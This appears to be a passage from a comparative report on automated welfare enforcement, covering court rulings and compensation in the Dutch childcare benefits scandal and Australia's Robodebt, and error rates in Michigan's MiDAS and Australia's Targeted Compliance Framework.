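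This test would not necessarily have helped the parents if it had existed in 2012. It applies fully only where an authority has discretion, and the Council then believed that article 26 left none. For decisions that an Act of Parliament dictates, the Council held in March 2023 that judges can depart from the Act only in exceptional cases, when circumstances exist that the legislature did not take into account. The Council's 2019 ruling that the office did have discretion was therefore the important step for parents.

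In 2023, the government published a draft bill that would strengthen the safeguards in the General Administrative Law Act and let authorities depart from a binding rule when its effects are disproportionate in an individual case. The bill had not become law when the parliamentary committee called for a general proportionality rule in February 2024.

### Australian decisions that bound nobody else

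In Australia, reviewers found the legal error within months of the online system's full launch. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat part-time on the tribunal for nearly forty years, ruled from March 2017 that averaged income could not establish a debt.

*Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney 2026), a published lecture, identifies three legal errors in the scheme. The first was using average income in place of actual income for each fortnight. In the earlier example, someone with an annual income of $26,000 could owe nothing or $5,850, so the annual total cannot establish either.

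The second error was reversing the burden of proof. The agency claimed that people owed it money, so it needed evidence of a debt. The scheme treated a recipient's silence as a substitute for that evidence, even though silence gave the agency no new information about the person's pay.

Carney's third objection was that the agency had not applied the correct standard of proof, which in an ordinary civil dispute requires a claim to be more likely true than not. Because so few of the agency's clients had stable incomes, an average could not show that a particular person had probably earned that amount in a particular fortnight.

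These decisions changed little outside the individual cases, partly because the tribunal was part of the executive. Its members could reconsider an official's decision and replace it, but only courts could settle what the law meant for everyone. When Carney set aside a debt, the agency had to comply in that case. It could still raise the next debt by the same method, and no other tribunal member had to agree with him.

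The first tier also did not publish its decisions. Its hearings were private, which protected people who had to discuss their finances, but it also kept recipients with the same kind of debt from finding out that somebody else had won. Welfare advocates and journalists had no published decisions to cite.

The remaining option was an appeal, but the government did not appeal against the first-tier decisions on averaging. People who had won had no reason to take their case further, and people who had lost were often disputing small sums without a lawyer. The government was best placed to appeal because it knew about all the decisions and was losing cases on a point that affected hundreds of thousands of debts. A second-tier decision would have been public, and the Federal Court could then have given a binding answer.

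Carney calls this the "gaming" of the tribunal's decisions and of early Federal Court test cases. A government lawyer could reasonably decline to appeal over a single debt of a few thousand dollars, but that is much harder to justify after a series of decisions rejecting the method itself, especially since Social Services' own lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014. Carney made some of the decisions himself, so he is not a neutral witness, but the government eventually conceded that he was right on the law.

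### Amato and Prygodicz

The concession came after two recipients went directly to the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service. Madeleine Masterton sued first, in early 2019. The agency then recalculated her debt as zero, so the court no longer had a dispute to decide, and the legality of averaging remained unresolved for everyone else.

Deanna Amato's case, which began in June 2019, went further. The agency had claimed about $2,750 from her and taken her tax refund towards it. It dropped this debt too, but the case continued over whether the original demand had been lawful. Meanwhile, in September, the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, advised it that averaged income alone could not support a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis.

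Eight days later the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. It declared the demand invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied them that Amato owed the debt. It also declared that the 10% recovery fee had no basis. Because the government had consented, the court did not write a full judgment weighing competing arguments. The orders were still the first by a court against averaging, and they came more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision.

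A class action led by Katherine Prygodicz sought redress for other people affected by Robodebt. The government settled it in November 2020, and Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. By then the government had admitted it had no proper legal basis for debts raised from averaged income. Murphy called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in the administration of social security and thought its defects should have been obvious to those in charge.

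He made no finding of negligence because the parties had settled. On the evidence then available, he was unwilling to conclude that the government had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later obtained the internal documents, and the class members reopened their claim, which led to a second settlement in 2025.

### What the right of appeal protected against

Dutch judges upheld a harsh reading of the law, while Australian tribunal members found the legal error but the agency did not apply their decisions to anyone else. A better-informed Australian tribunal would have made little difference, since Carney, one of its members, had already identified the error. The Dutch Council of State had the authority over other cases that the Australian tribunal lacked. It used that authority to uphold the harsh reading for years, then to end it for all pending cases in October 2019.

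An appeal could correct a mistake about one person's facts, but it helped only those who appealed, and often only after collection had begun. Where the rule itself was wrong, appeals could correct it only if reviewers recognised the error and somebody then applied their rulings to other people. Dutch reviewers failed to recognise the error, while Australia failed to apply its reviewers' rulings more widely.

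Appeals are also a poor way to find errors that nobody notices. Carney's other example is income apportionment, the older practice of spreading pay across benefit periods that the Ombudsman examined after Robodebt. According to Carney, it went undetected from 2004 to 2020. It could change payments by small amounts each fortnight, and a person who loses a few dollars without knowing why has no reason to appeal.

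He concludes that Australian law has become good at handling individual grievances but still handles mass ones badly. The Royal Commission recommended making first-tier decisions more visible. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions that contain significant conclusions of law, and a special panel can issue guidance that other members must consider. An agency could still comply with a published decision only in that case, but it could no longer do so unnoticed.

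### Suing the Dutch state afterwards

Some Dutch parents have since turned to the civil courts, which can declare that the state acted unlawfully and award damages. The demands against them had often become final long ago, so the courts first had to decide whether that barred a claim. On 25 and 26 April 2023 the district courts of Overijssel and Rotterdam ruled in favour of parents. The burden of proof, which many parents had earlier failed to meet, was now on the state. According to the government's answers to MPs, published by the Tweede Kamer (2023), both courts held that the state had not sufficiently shown that the office had considered proportionality in its decisions.

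The government accepted the Rotterdam judgment and, with it, liability for the decisions for which the compensation operation had offered compensation. It did not accept the Overijssel judgment in full, but agreed that it could not prove the office had considered proportionality. In a passage quoted in further answers from the Tweede Kamer (2023), the Overijssel court explained that compensation did not make the lawsuit pointless, because parents could get recognition of an unlawful act only from a judge, not through the compensation schemes.

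In the Overijssel case, the family from Nijverdal won on liability but was still fighting over the amount of its damages in September 2026. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reports that independent research in the case had attributed psychological harm in the parents and their children to the affair. According to the family's lawyer, this was the first time anyone had established such a link in civil proceedings. The research covers one family, so it does not show how common such harm is.

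The district court in The Hague went further on 25 November 2026 and held the state liable to the children of an affected mother. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* gives the facts of the case. The three children were born between 2006 and 2010. For 2007 and for 2011 to 2017, the office reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 in benefits from their mother, part of it rightly. In 2017 a seizure of her wages left her with €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She stated that she had lost her home twice because of the debts, and the state did not dispute this.

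The state had acknowledged liability to the mother in 2024 and awarded her €197,092 in total. The children had received fixed payments of €8,000, €6,000 and €8,000, and the state argued that it owed them nothing more. The court considered these payments financial support rather than compensation for actual damage, so they did not block a civil claim.

According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the court first reasoned that the rules the office had broken protected the parent who applied for the benefit, but did not protect children against the kind of damage these children claimed. The state's liability to the mother therefore did not automatically extend to them.

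The children won on a separate ground, an unwritten duty of care. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges the government to consider the interests of any child involved in a decision. These children depended on the family's income, and the state could foresee how eight years of repayment demands, offset against new benefits, would affect that income. The office should therefore have considered the children's interests as well as the mother's, and it did not do so sufficiently.

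The court limited its ruling to an exceptional case of very large sums over many years, and did not accept that every child in the affair could claim. It still has to determine the damage, which will be difficult because the file suggests that other things in the family also affected the children. The judgment is interim, and the state can appeal once the court has given its final judgment. The court strongly advised both sides to settle.

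Other children's claims may fail much earlier. In June 2026 the district court of Midden-Nederland decided a case brought by the children of another mother whom the compensation operation had recognised as a victim. The dispute depended on the office's records of its letters. *Vragen van het lid Ceulemans (JA21) aan de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ceulemans, 2026) presents the judgment as evidence that the family had received compensation on mistaken grounds. The state secretary replied, in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, that the government would never reclaim the money.

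Also on 25 November 2026, the Council of State (Raad van State) ruled on the label of intent or gross negligence, which had barred parents from a personal payment plan. Parents who wrongly received the label can claim a payment under the compensation law. The Council's summary, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026), concerns a woman whose claim the benefits office had refused because it found no trace of the label in its systems. She objected that she could not check this. The judges had staff demonstrate at the hearing how they searched.

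The Council decided that the office need not hand over the whole collection file, but that its duty to disclose depends on what the file contains:

- If the office refused a payment plan or debt settlement for some other reason, it must supply the documents about that reason.
- If the file contains no request for such an arrangement but shows that the office applied the standard payment plan, it must supply the documents about the standard plan.
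- If the file contains neither, the office must explain how and in which systems it searched, and respond to what the parent has put forward.

The office could not simply answer that there was no label, and it had to account for documents that it could not find. It had ten weeks to investigate and make a new decision in the woman's case, after which the Council would give its final ruling.

A week later, in *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (Raad van State, 2026), the Council set the penalty for late decisions on compensation for parents' actual damage at zero until 3 June 2027. The judges were certain that a penalty would not make the office decide faster. About 16,000 parents were still waiting for such a decision, and the office could not tell the judges how long one generally took. The Council therefore kept the statutory period of two weeks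 for an overdue decision, though it knew this was unrealistic. It acknowledged the tension with parents' right to effective legal protection, which the Midden-Nederland court had pointed out in July, and will reconsider the exemption after that date.

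## The numbers: people affected, error rates and the cost of repair

Neither government knows how many people its scheme wronged. The Dutch total covers parents who applied for compensation and were recognised as victims. It leaves out anyone who never applied, and it may include parents whom the tax office had treated correctly. The Australian total covers people who received a debt based on averaged income, including some who had been overpaid.

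### The Dutch totals

Parents could apply until the end of 2023. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on the compensation operation, gives the position on 31 December 2025:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| People who applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Parents who gave up after failing the first test | 5,286 |
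| Children who qualify for a payment of their own | 122,715 |
| Children already paid | 115,368 |
| Former partners already paid €10,000 | 5,261 |

The operation therefore recognised about 63% of applicants. These totals should now change little. In March 2026, Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* still gave rounded figures of 69,000 applicants and over 43,000 recognised parents. The letter accompanying the Dutch government's next progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026), describes the assessments as practically complete.

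The operation assessed each applicant twice, first with a quick test and then with a full assessment, in which a personal case handler went through the records year by year and wrote down the parent's account. According to the Dutch government's *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a set of answers to MPs, 14,805 parents failed the quick test but passed the full assessment, a third of everyone recognised. Another 92 succeeded only after objecting. Either the quick test missed many victims or the full assessment was generous. A dispute that began in 2026 suggests that generosity explains part of the gap.

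Recognised parents get back the benefit that the office wrongly reclaimed, plus 25% of that amount for material damage and €500 for every half-year between the first adverse letter and the compensation decision. The total is at least €30,000. If the office wrongly reclaimed €13,500 from a family in 2012 and the operation decided the case in 2024, the family would be due €3,375 for material damage and €12,000 for the twelve years that passed. With the €13,500 added, the sum is €28,875, so the family receives the €30,000 minimum.

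| Award after the full assessment | Parents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €30,000 | 26,532 | 61% |
| €30,001 to €60,000 | 11,704 | 27% |
| €60,001 to €90,000 | 3,574 | 8% |
| Over €90,000 | 1,864 | 4% |

The average award is €40,418. Because of the minimum, a parent who had to repay a few hundred euros can receive as much as the family in the example.

### What the Dutch repair costs

The government told MPs that the compensation operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025 and that it expected the total to be no more than €11.6 billion. That is about €158,000 for each recognised parent so far and about €265,000 in all, several times the average award. Awards from the assessments and the fixed €30,000 payments account for just over €1.7 billion of the spending to date. The state has also waived €1.06 billion that parents owed to public bodies and paid off private debts for 15,502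 parents, at an average of €13,921 each. Other spending goes on municipal support, legal aid and a large staff.

The staff of the Dutch compensation scheme grew from 420 full-time posts in January 2021 to 2,320 in January 2025, then fell to 1,562 a year later. Interpolating between the January figures gives about 8,000 staff-years, or roughly five weeks of full-time work per applicant. This overstates the time spent on assessments, since the same staff also handle objections and the cases of children and former partners. Much of the work is going through individual files to find out what officials had decided in bulk.

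Even with this many staff, the operation is late. Judges have ordered it 17,937 times to decide within a set period, and it missed the deadline in 14,083 of those cases. The Council of State has stopped attaching penalties to late decisions on actual damage, but the district court of Midden-Nederland refused in July 2026 to follow it. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that the district court still imposes a penalty of €50 a day, up to €15,000 per case, because parents cannot enforce a ruling without one.

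The final cost depends largely on parents who claim further damage, such as the loss of a house, a job or their health. By March 2026 about 19,000 had applied, and the operation had settled about 3,300 of these claims. Some 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to switch to one of two faster routes that pay fixed sums for each type of loss. A foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, runs one of these routes, and its settlements average over €76,000. If the remaining 15,700 claims settled at that average, they would cost about €1.2 billion, although the early cases may not be typical. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, the foundation was settling about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to settle at least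 675 a month to meet the government's target of the end of 2027.

### The Australian totals

*Robodebt*, a case study by Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023), gives the Royal Commission's totals. The agency sent letters to more than a million current and former welfare recipients, sometimes with four to ten follow-ups, and raised debts against 433,000 people. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 of them and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

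The two sums almost certainly overlap. When Justice Murphy approved the first class-action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, of which the agency had collected about A$751 million. So the A$1.751 billion is probably the value of all the debts, including the part people had already paid. It comes to about A$4,000 per person.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total value of the debts | A$1.751 billion |
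| Part already collected, then refunded | A$746 million |
| First class-action settlement (2020) | A$112 million |
| Second class-action settlement (2025) | A$475 million |

The refunds only returned people's own money. Compensation for the harm the scheme caused came from the two settlements, which together provide A$587 million, or about A$1,360 each if spread evenly over 433,000 people. When the government agreed to the second settlement in September 2025, it also agreed to pay up to A$60 million for administering the payments and up to A$13.5 million in legal costs.

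Clarke and colleagues estimated Robodebt's net cost at about A$3 billion. They made this estimate before the second settlement. The government had expected the scheme to save A$1.1 billion. Clarke and colleagues also report official estimates that welfare overpayments in Australia amount to between A$1.5 billion and A$4 billion a year, although other estimates are less than a tenth of that. These estimates matter because the size of the overpayment problem was the main reason for enforcing the rules in bulk.

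Robodebt had about ten times as many recognised victims as the Dutch scheme. Repair costs far more per person in the Netherlands, partly because the all-or-nothing rule created much larger debts and partly because the Dutch government pays for consequences such as a lost home. Australia could identify most of its victims from its own debt records and refund them without asking what had happened to them.

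### What the 20% error rate measured

In early 2017 journalists reported that Robodebt had an error rate of 20%, which was the share of people contacted who turned out to owe nothing. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) put the number of errors at around 4,000 a week out of 20,000 debt collection notices, but the 20,000 were initial letters.

The agency objected that a letter asking for an explanation is not an error just because the recipient gives a satisfactory one, and Glenn agreed. The objection is sound for the letters, but it does not address how many of the debts in the other 80% of cases were wrong.

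Several other percentages describe different parts of the scheme:

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reported error rate, early 2017 | About 20% | People contacted who owed nothing |
| Debts changed on request | About 16%, later 8% | Debts the agency reduced or cancelled after the recipient got in touch |
| Averaged debts by 27 January 2017 | 76% | People in the online system with a debt based on averaging |
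| Invalid debts over the whole scheme | At most 43% | 433,000 people with such debts, out of more than a million who received letters |

The last two figures come closest to the share of debts later refunded. They differ because the first covers the system's harshest months, before staff began phoning people again. For every 20,000 letters, they imply between 8,000 and 15,000 people with a debt that the government could not legally establish. The refunds covered debts based wholly or partly on averaged income, whether or not the person had been overpaid, so they show how many debts lacked a lawful basis. The share of people who owed nothing is unknown, but it was probably well above the 20% who managed to clear themselves, given how few people had stable earnings.

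### The work behind 20,000 letters a week

Volume rose roughly 52-fold, from about 20,000 investigations a year to about 20,000 letters a week. The agency's own plan supports the weekly figure. The agency expected about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, nearly all after the system went into full operation in September, or a little over 19,000 a week.

At two hours per case, 20,000 letters a week would require 40,000 hours of work, or about 1,050 full-time staff on a 38-hour week. The two hours are an assumption, and a case in which the officer had to chase an employer for payroll records would have taken longer.

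| Hours per case | Staff for 20,000 cases a year | Staff for 20,000 cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 526 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,053 |
| 5 | 51 | 2,632 |

Accounting for holidays and sick leave would raise these figures by perhaps a fifth. Even so, 1,050 people is less than half the peak staff of the Dutch compensation operation.

Australia's budget proposal planned 866,857 reviews. If staff had spent two hours on each, the work would have taken about 880 staff-years. At A$100,000 a year per member of staff, that would have cost about A$88 million, a small part of the forecast savings of A$1.1 billion. The results of the checks were a greater threat to the savings, because officers with payslips would have cancelled or reduced many of the debts that averaging produced.

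Automation also moved work onto recipients. If 20,000 people a week each spent two hours looking for old payslips and filling in the online form, they did 40,000 hours of unpaid work a week. One in five, or 4,000 people a week, did it only to show that they owed nothing. At that rate, more than 150,000 people would have done so over the 783,000 interventions planned for the year.

### The dispute over wrongly compensated parents

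In 2020 the Dutch government expected several thousand victims, but it eventually compensated about 44,000 people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims, citing internal emails and memos and conversations with seven people closely involved (summarised in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). At the minimum of €30,000 each, 20,000 awards would have cost at least €600 million.

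The operation had recognised these parents because the tax office had apparently stopped or cut their benefit without first writing to them. A parent who gets no letter cannot send in the missing papers, so the government treated such a decision as evidence of bias. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament of 17 March, explains why the operation assumed that letters had not gone out. Officials designed the policy in 2020 around the CAF cases, which staff had handled manually with no central record of correspondence. They assumed the records were just as incomplete in the ordinary mass process, where computers produced and sent many of the letters.

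Given that assumption, if the office had cancelled a benefit because a parent did not respond, the operation accepted the cancellation as justified only if it could find a copy of the letter. The systems held copies only from 2017 onwards. For earlier years, the operation recognised a parent as a victim if they said no letter had arrived, because nobody could show otherwise.

However, the Benefits department was still using a database with the dates of request letters, reminders and replies. The government's internal auditors examined it in *Nieuwe data non respons*. For 130 parents who had received compensation because of bias, they looked up one benefit year between 2007 and 2019. They found a record of a request letter for all 130 and of a first reminder for 129. If the auditors drew these cases at random, the true share of such parents without a recorded request letter is very probably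 below about 2%. When the state secretary presented the audit to parliament on 6 February 2026, she wrote that the information in the database was considered correct and complete (Dutch Ministry of Finance, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026).

The database contains dates but not the letters, so it cannot show that a letter reached the right address or told the parent clearly which papers were missing. It is also weaker evidence about replies than about outgoing letters. The ministry acknowledged that a reply could be missing from the records if a parent had not used the standard form, and that staff did not always process papers parents handed in at an office.

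State secretary Sandra Palmen, whose 2017 memo had condemned the treatment of the CAF 11 parents, declined to estimate how many awards were mistaken. The ministry likewise told NRC that it could not draw a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file. Palmen explained that parents could qualify on several grounds, such as an excessively harsh application of the law or an unjustified label of intent or gross negligence. Once assessors had recognised a parent because of a missing letter, they did not look for other signs of bias. A parent whom the office had written to twice might therefore still have been entitled to compensation.

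This is a good objection to treating 20,000 as an established number. Nobody examined the other grounds in these parents' files, so the ministry also cannot show that they were victims. The government could narrow the uncertainty without reopening every award by fully reassessing a random sample. Under government policy, parents keep their money unless they knowingly gave false information or knew they had no right to it, so a sample need not have threatened anyone's award.

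The two sides also disagree about when the ministry knew. NRC's sources said that officials had warned from the start that letters had gone out, and that successive state secretaries knew about the records and blocked their use. Palmen confirmed in the letter that staff had questioned the policy before 2024 and that one warning concerned information about letters sent in a particular period, but wrote that the first concrete indication of a full database came in the summer of 2024. NRC's sources also said that ministers and senior officials feared people would accuse the government of treating citizens unfairly again.

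The district court of Midden-Nederland gave the first court ruling on such a family, in the case that MPs had raised with the state secretary. Welingelichte Kringen, a Dutch news site, summarises NRC's report of it. The family had received more than €690,000 from the state. Two of the children, now adults, had been paid €8,000 and €10,000 and sued for more. The tax office had reclaimed tens of thousands of euros from their mother for 2006 to 2009. In the early years she had sent her papers late. For 2008 and 2009 she had received almost €50,000 but, according to the office, had not proved that the children attended childcare. She did not object, and repaid the money over eight years.

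The court accepted the letter records as evidence that the office had repeatedly asked her for proof between 2007 and 2009. It concluded that, based on what is now known, the office had not been biased against her and its demands were high but lawful. The children's lawyer called the reasoning too simple and said an appeal was likely. The ruling concerns one claim by children over events before the 2012 crackdown, but it shows that judges may trust the database over the assumption on which the operation had based its awards.

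The audit greatly weakens the claim that the tax office stopped benefits without warning in its ordinary mass process. It does not change the findings about the Dadim parents, whom the office had treated as a group, or about the all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent could answer both the request and the reminder and still lose a full year's benefit over one missing signature. Subtracting 20,000 from 43,753 would therefore not give the number of real victims.

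The operation now uses the database when it decides objections, so parents whose cases are still open can face evidence that was not used against parents whose cases closed earlier.

### Harms that the totals miss

The compensation payments are a poor measure of harm to families because the scheme deliberately relaxed the requirement to prove cause. In the two fixed-sum routes, a parent has to make it plausible, but not strictly prove, that an event such as the loss of a home took place. The scheme then usually presumes that the repayment demand caused it. But parents who repaid less than €2,000 a year for one or two years, or whose demand the office quickly corrected, must explain the connection unless the office had stopped the benefit while the child was still in childcare, had taken at least a year to restore it, or had made the demand when the family lived at or below the subsistence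 level. Parents can ask for an individual calculation instead, but it examines cause more strictly and may produce a lower sum.

Some hardship is documented, whatever its cause. The operation used an emergency procedure for 242 parents who faced eviction or the seizure of their property. By the end of 2025, 1,656 families living abroad, in 45 countries, had registered for support, and 185 had returned to the Netherlands with the operation's help. These counts do not show how many families had left because of their debts. The evidence on health is even weaker. Clarke and colleagues describe hundreds of thousands of anxious people in Australia, many thousands of them vulnerable. This reasonably describes the people the scheme reached, but it does not measure illness. The Dutch research on the Nijverdal family examined cause, but only for one household.

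The best-known harm in the Dutch scandal is the removal of children from their parents. The Dutch government's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), a letter to parliament of 25 September, concerns support for young people whom the authorities had placed in care and whose parents were victims of the affair. It describes an accumulation of government interventions, which began with the wrongful demands. Statistics Netherlands has counted well over a thousand such children since 2015, but whether the debts led to the removals is much harder to establish. In 2022 the agency compared affected families with otherwise similar ones and found that being a victim had not, in general, made child protection measures more likely. This is evidence against a large average effect, but it does not rule out that debt was decisive in particular families, and families in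 the comparison group may have had debts of their own.

The death counts in both countries include deaths that may be unrelated to the enforcement. The Dutch scheme for surviving relatives covers 541 applicants who have died, from any cause, out of nearly 70,000 people followed over several years. In Australia, the Department of Human Services told the Senate that 2,030 people had died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving a Robodebt letter. The department did not know why they died, and many welfare recipients are seriously ill. To estimate how many of these deaths the letters contributed to, researchers would need the causes of death and the death rate among similar people who received no letter.

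The evidence about individual suicides is more direct. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who took their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts. Their testimony and the agency's records document the demands and the order of events, but the link between the debts and the deaths rests on what the families knew of their sons' state of mind.

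## Other automated welfare systems, with and without a human step

The Dutch scheme and Robodebt differed too much for a comparison to show how much a human step helps. Two other systems allow a closer test. In Michigan, one computer system made some fraud findings alone and others with staff involved, and the state later reviewed both kinds. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises unemployed people who miss compulsory appointments and tasks, an official examined each case before software cancelled the payment.

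### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Bridge Michigan describes MiDAS as designed to operate without human oversight. In August 2015 the agency stopped making fully automatic findings and left the decision to trained staff. It then reviewed the earlier cases, and its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports its progress as of May 2017.

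| | Computer alone | Computer with some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | More than 20,000 | About 28,000 |
| Reviewed | In 2016 | 14,454 by May 2017 |
| Findings that proved wrong | 93% | 47.5% (6,872 cases) |

Cases with staff involvement had an error rate about half as high, but this does not show that staff caused the whole difference. Cases were not assigned to the two groups at random, so staff may have received the stronger ones, or those in which the claimant had replied. "Some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a click. The 47.5% was also an interim figure covering about half the group, and in both groups the agency was reviewing its own decisions.

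In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wage information. This error, which also produced false debts in Robodebt, could support an accusation of fraud in Michigan.

Averaging accounts for about 4,950 of the 6,872 reversals. The other 1,900 or so were 13% of the findings reviewed. Most of the errors in the group with staff involvement came from averaging, a proxy that staff had either used themselves or failed to question, much as Australian compliance officers averaged incomes by hand in 2015.

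One plausible reason the computer alone had an even higher error rate is that fraud involves intent. Wage records can show that two figures differ but not why, and an official who reads a claimant's explanation at least has a chance of finding out. The error rates of 93% for the computer alone and 47.5% with a human step are compatible with the human step helping a good deal while still leaving nearly half of the accusations wrong.

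If the interim rate held for the whole second group, the agency made about 32,000 wrong findings. Bridge Michigan gives a higher figure of 40,000 people with valid claims, many of whom had to repay money. The agency later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

### How Australia penalises missed appointments

The Targeted Compliance Framework has applied since July 2018 to Australians who must look for work in return for income support. They agree to a job plan, apply for a set number of jobs and attend appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that ran Robodebt, imposes the penalties. Contracted employment services providers help people find work and also report those who miss a requirement.

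Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out the stages:

1. If someone misses an obligation without a valid reason, the provider records a demerit.
2. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person about whether they can manage the requirements. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds them capable, they enter the "Penalty Zone".
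3. In the Penalty Zone, a reported failure suspends the payment immediately. A Services Australia official then investigates whether the person had a reasonable excuse.
4. Without one, the first failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

The basic payment in August 2025 ranged from $715.10 to $836.50 a fortnight for most recipients. Research cited by the Ombudsman put the poverty line for a single adult at $978. Few recipients could therefore save enough to cover a month without income.

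### When "must" became "may"

Until April 2022, the rule was that the official "must" cancel the payment at the third failure if the person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Software could easily apply this rule, because the outcome was fixed once the question of the excuse was answered.

An amendment that month changed "must" to "may". Officials now had discretion, and had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response to the failure. The memorandum explaining the bill gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment and turns up later the same day.

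| Question | Law before April 2022 | Law afterwards | Practice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the person persistently missed obligations? | Official decides | Official decides | Official decides |
| Did they have a reasonable excuse? | Official decides | Official decides | Official decides |
| Is cancellation the right response? | Does not arise | Official decides | Nobody decides |
| Cancelling the payment | Compulsory | Only if the official chooses it | Software, once the official records that there was no excuse |

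Staff went on working as before. Recording the failure triggered the cancellation, and no official had a chance to decide against it. The Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful because neither the software nor the official had considered the question that parliament had added. Automation alone did not make them unlawful, since social security law allows computer programs to make decisions.

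Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia made 985 of these cancellations, about 36 a month, affecting 964 people. An official had already opened the file and spoken to the person, so asking one more question would have taken very little work. Robodebt's designers could at least argue that staff could not investigate hundreds of thousands of discrepancies.

### How two agencies missed the change

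DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers knew that software carried out the cancellations, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what "may" implied. The lawyers later told the Ombudsman that they had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions. According to the memorandum to the bill, processes would stay the same.

Services Australia came close to catching the error. In April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". Four days later DEWR replied by email that the bill was meant to give existing practice better legal support. The Ombudsman found no record of further questions from Services Australia, and the government introduced the bill a month later.

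The agencies' routine checks could not have revealed the problem either. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, and it did. Services Australia's quality checks looked for decisions that legislation did not support, but the checkers also believed that legislation supported the automatic cancellations. To find the error, someone had to compare the amended section with a description of what the software did.

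Outside lawyers eventually raised the issue in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department waited almost six weeks before formally requesting advice on it, and received a draft in March 2024. It did not stop the cancellations until 4 July, which left job seekers to bear the risk. The Ombudsman thought it unclear whether DEWR should have acted on the first warning, but considered that by March it knew enough to stop at once.

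The pause did not cover a separate provision under which another 45 people automatically lost payments. DEWR paused that provision in September. It did not brief the Ombudsman's office until November 2024, and in February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters warning people of a cancellation that could no longer happen.

### What discretion would have changed

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined how DEWR handled compensation for the 964 people. The department reviewed each file and offered compensation only to those who would have kept their payment if an official had exercised the discretion lawfully.

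By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, or 68%. This is the closest measure in these cases of how much the missing consideration mattered. All of these people had already been through a human step, in which an official found no reasonable excuse. When officials later considered whether cancellation was appropriate, they concluded in about two-thirds of cases that it was not.

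The figure could be wrong in either direction. DEWR carried out the review with hindsight and under public scrutiny, and may have been more generous than a busy caseworker in 2022. But old files may lack facts that would have helped someone, and 54 of those refused had sent in more information for a second look.

The 604 people paid by that date received $872,963.80 in total, an average of $1,445. That is roughly two fortnights of benefit at the lowest rate, so the payments mostly replaced what people had lost and added little for the resulting harm. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid penalties on overdue bills had to make a separate claim.

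The Ombudsman considered this approach unfair because it required people to find evidence about events up to three years earlier to correct an error that the agencies alone had made. In his view, DEWR should have asked everyone about their losses first and then decided on an amount. He also criticised the letters for not telling people when the cancellation had happened or how much they would receive.

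First Nations people made up 46% of the 964 people whose payments Services Australia had unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16% of people using the provider-run service. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or serious difficulty with reading or language. An official with discretion could have taken these circumstances into account even where they did not excuse the particular failure.

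### What officials learned by talking to people

The human step works at the reasonable-excuse stage. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported against people in the Penalty Zone. Its staff rejected 27% of these reports, or about 4,900, after speaking to the person involved.

Illness accounted for 21% of these rejections, and confusion about the date, time or place for another 21%. A major personal crisis explained 10% and homelessness 5%. In 7% there had been no failure, for instance because nobody had properly notified the person or because they had attended on time. Providers could have discovered much of this by asking, which software working only from the provider's report could not do.

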